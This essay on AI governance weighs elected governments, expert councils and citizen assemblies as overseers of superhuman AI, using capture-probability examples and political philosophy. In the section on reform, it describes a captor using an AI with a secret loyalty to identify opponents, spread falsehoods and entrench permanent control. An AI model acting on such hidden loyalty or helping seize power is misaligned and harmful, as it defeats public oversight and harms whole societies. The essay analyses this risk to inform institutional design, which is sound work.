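How long capture lasts matters as much as how often it happens. Suppose an elected government stays free of capture for 20 years on average, and voters then take four years to remove the captor. Suppose also that a council stays free for 100 years on average, but its captor then keeps control for 50. The elected government spends 4 of every 24 years under a captor, or 17% of the time. The council spends 50 of every 150, or 33%, even though it is captured far less often.

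### Where insulation works

Some insulated bodies resist short-term pressure. Evidence from central banks suggests that inflation tends to rise after politicians replace a governor for political reasons, so an independent governor probably prevents some harm that elected politicians would cause.

Central banks have advantages that a stewardship council would lack. The public can compare monthly inflation figures with the bank's target. A legislature that dislikes the results can change the law, and a bad decision on interest rates is usually reversible. There is no comparable measure of whether a council is benefiting humanity, so outsiders might be unable to tell its good years from its bad ones.

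The success of central banks is therefore a good argument for expert bodies with narrow, measurable tasks, such as testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon, but it does little to support a council with general power over AI.

### Whether competence gives a right to rule

The philosopher Jason Brennan argued in *Against Democracy* (2016) that political systems are tools to be judged by their results. On this view, people have a right to competent decisions, as a defendant has a right to a competent jury, but no basic right to an equal say. One system Brennan discusses keeps ordinary elections but gives a veto over laws to a body of people who have passed a competence test. A stewardship council that could block uses of AI but not order any would be similar.

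However, if we judge these bodies by their results, we must include their results under capture. Suppose that the elected government and the council from the earlier example each make the right decision only 20% of the time when captured. When free, the council is right 90% of the time and the government 75%. Over the long run, the council is right about 67% of the time and the government about 66%, so the council's greater skill barely makes up for the longer periods it spends captured.

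The council would win clearly if the period of capture were slightly shorter and lose if it were slightly longer. Brennan's approach is therefore compatible with either side. It requires estimates of how often captors would succeed and how long they would keep control, which nobody has for AI oversight bodies.

David Estlund, another philosopher, objected in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that knowing better doesn't entitle someone to give orders. He called the opposite assumption the "expert/boss fallacy". He accepts that some people know more about politics than others. But he thinks power over people needs a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people will disagree about who the experts are. Dahl made a similar point with the example of a doctor, who may know the best treatment but has no right to impose it.

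Estlund's objection would apply even to a council that no one could capture. It is weaker when a company's board declines to sell a product, because refusing a customer is different from commanding one. It is much stronger against a council that decides how a whole society may use superhuman AI, since most of the people affected would never have agreed to obey it.

A legislature could answer the objection by creating the council itself and keeping the power to abolish it. The council's authority would then come from voters rather than from its members' expertise. But anyone who captured the legislature could then use the threat of abolition against the council. This makes it difficult to keep the council answerable to an honest legislature while protecting it from a captured one.

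### A large assembly chosen by lot

The political theorist Hélène Landemore thinks neither elected politicians nor small groups of experts are the natural rulers. In *Democratic Reason* (2012) she argued that a large group of ordinary people can often solve a problem better than a few experts can, because its members see it in more varied ways. *Open Democracy* (2020) proposes giving large assemblies, drawn by lot from all citizens, a central role in lawmaking.

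A large assembly drawn at random from all citizens is much harder to fill with a captor's supporters. If 30% of the population already agrees with the captor, a randomly drawn body of five has about a 16% chance of having a majority who do. For an assembly of 151, the chance is less than one in a million. The captor also can't improve its odds by influencing a shortlist, as it could in a lottery among 30 experts, because every citizen is on the list.

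A large assembly helps much less if the captor controls what its members learn. If each of 151 members judges a safety question independently and is right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 89% of the time. That falls to about 11% if a misleading briefing lowers each member's accuracy to 45%. People with no background in AI would depend heavily on briefings, and the company being overseen would be an obvious source.

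An assembly would also be too slow for emergencies and too large to trust with dangerous secrets. It is best suited to questions that have no expert answer, such as how much risk a society should accept in return for faster medical progress. It could also choose the members of a small expert body and decide whether to renew their terms. This would prevent the club-like succession that Dahl feared, and experts could still make the urgent technical decisions.

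### When a captor could prevent reform

Outsiders can still reform most captured agencies. In 1978 Congress passed a law to end the Civil Aeronautics Board's control over airline routes and fares, and the board closed a few years later. The airlines it had protected could lobby against the law but had no power to stop Congress from meeting.

A captor who controlled a stewardship council and its superhuman AI might be able to use the AI to identify opposition organisers, flood the public with persuasive falsehoods, and replace the soldiers and officials who might otherwise refuse the captor's orders. If the AI had a secret loyalty to the captor, the captor might keep control even after losing its seats on the council. Dahl thought people who had given away their authority could recover it only by revolution, but a captor with such an AI might defeat a revolution too.

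The possibility of permanent capture greatly strengthens the argument against rule by small expert bodies. A society can weigh the harm from ordinary capture against the benefits of expertise, because the capture will eventually end. But a single permanent capture outweighs any number of good decisions made before it. Even if a council's members had served faithfully for 30 years, that record would offer little reassurance if the next majority could take permanent control.

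The same reasoning applies to an elected government with the same AI. Elections protect the public because voters can remove a government that has gone wrong. Voters would lose that protection if a government could prevent the next honest election, even if it had won the last one fairly. Madison argued that a majority can outvote a small faction, but this doesn't help if the faction no longer has to accept the result.

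If capture is permanent, the elected government might even be the worse choice. In the earlier example, captors took over the government once every 20 years on average (a 5% chance each year) and the council once every 100 years (1%). The government did better overall only because voters could remove the captors quickly. If nobody can remove them, the government has about an 8% chance of staying free of capture for 50 years, compared with about 61% for the council.

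Those figures are invented, and the council's advantage may not exist. Control of superhuman AI would attract far more determined captors than control of interest rates, and they would have fewer people to influence in a council of nine than in a government with a legislature and courts. Even with the example's figures, the council has a 39% chance of permanent capture within 50 years. An institution needs a yearly capture risk of about 0.1% to have a 90% chance of avoiding capture for a century. Probably no human institution with so much power has been that secure.

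Nuclear weapons are again the closest precedent. Van Buuren's *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* compares different ideas of what nuclear strategy requires and concludes that none makes the weapons sufficiently compatible with democracy. The problems include secrecy and the concentration of power in the executive, both of which would tempt a government with decisive AI.

Being elected doesn't guarantee effective power either. Dahl quotes an official who was responsible, from the Johnson to the Carter administration, for the case containing the US president's nuclear launch messages. The official said no president could open it, because only certain aides, junior officers and the head of the White House Military Office had the combination. An elected leader who depended on a few engineers to instruct a superhuman AI would be in a similar position, and a captor would need to capture only the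 engineers.

Dahl advised choosing the system with the least bad worst case. He called an imperfect democracy a misfortune for its people and an imperfect authoritarian government an abomination. His argument is a strong reason to prefer democracy if elections continue, but it doesn't help in choosing between a council and an elected government if either could use AI to end elections, because their worst cases are then the same.

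Elected governments still begin with an authority that most citizens accept, which answers Estlund's objection at least until they misuse it. Working courts, opposition parties and a free press may also reveal an attempt to capture the government before it is complete. Both advantages come from institutions around the government, and a legislature could place a council under some of the same ones.

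The argument from irreversibility also depends on whether AI would be decisive. None of today's oversight bodies controls a system that could stop a court or legislature from acting, and California was able to sue OpenAI in November 2026. If several countries or companies had systems of similar strength, a group that captured one could not easily prevent the others from helping its opponents.

Dividing control this way would make permanent capture less likely, but it has serious drawbacks. Rivals might neglect safety to keep up with each other, and each additional owner of a superhuman system might misuse it or lose control of it. Someone who thinks misuse or loss of control is the greater danger could reasonably prefer a single council despite the risk of capture. They would still have reason to want a council that could not use its AI against the people able to dissolve it.
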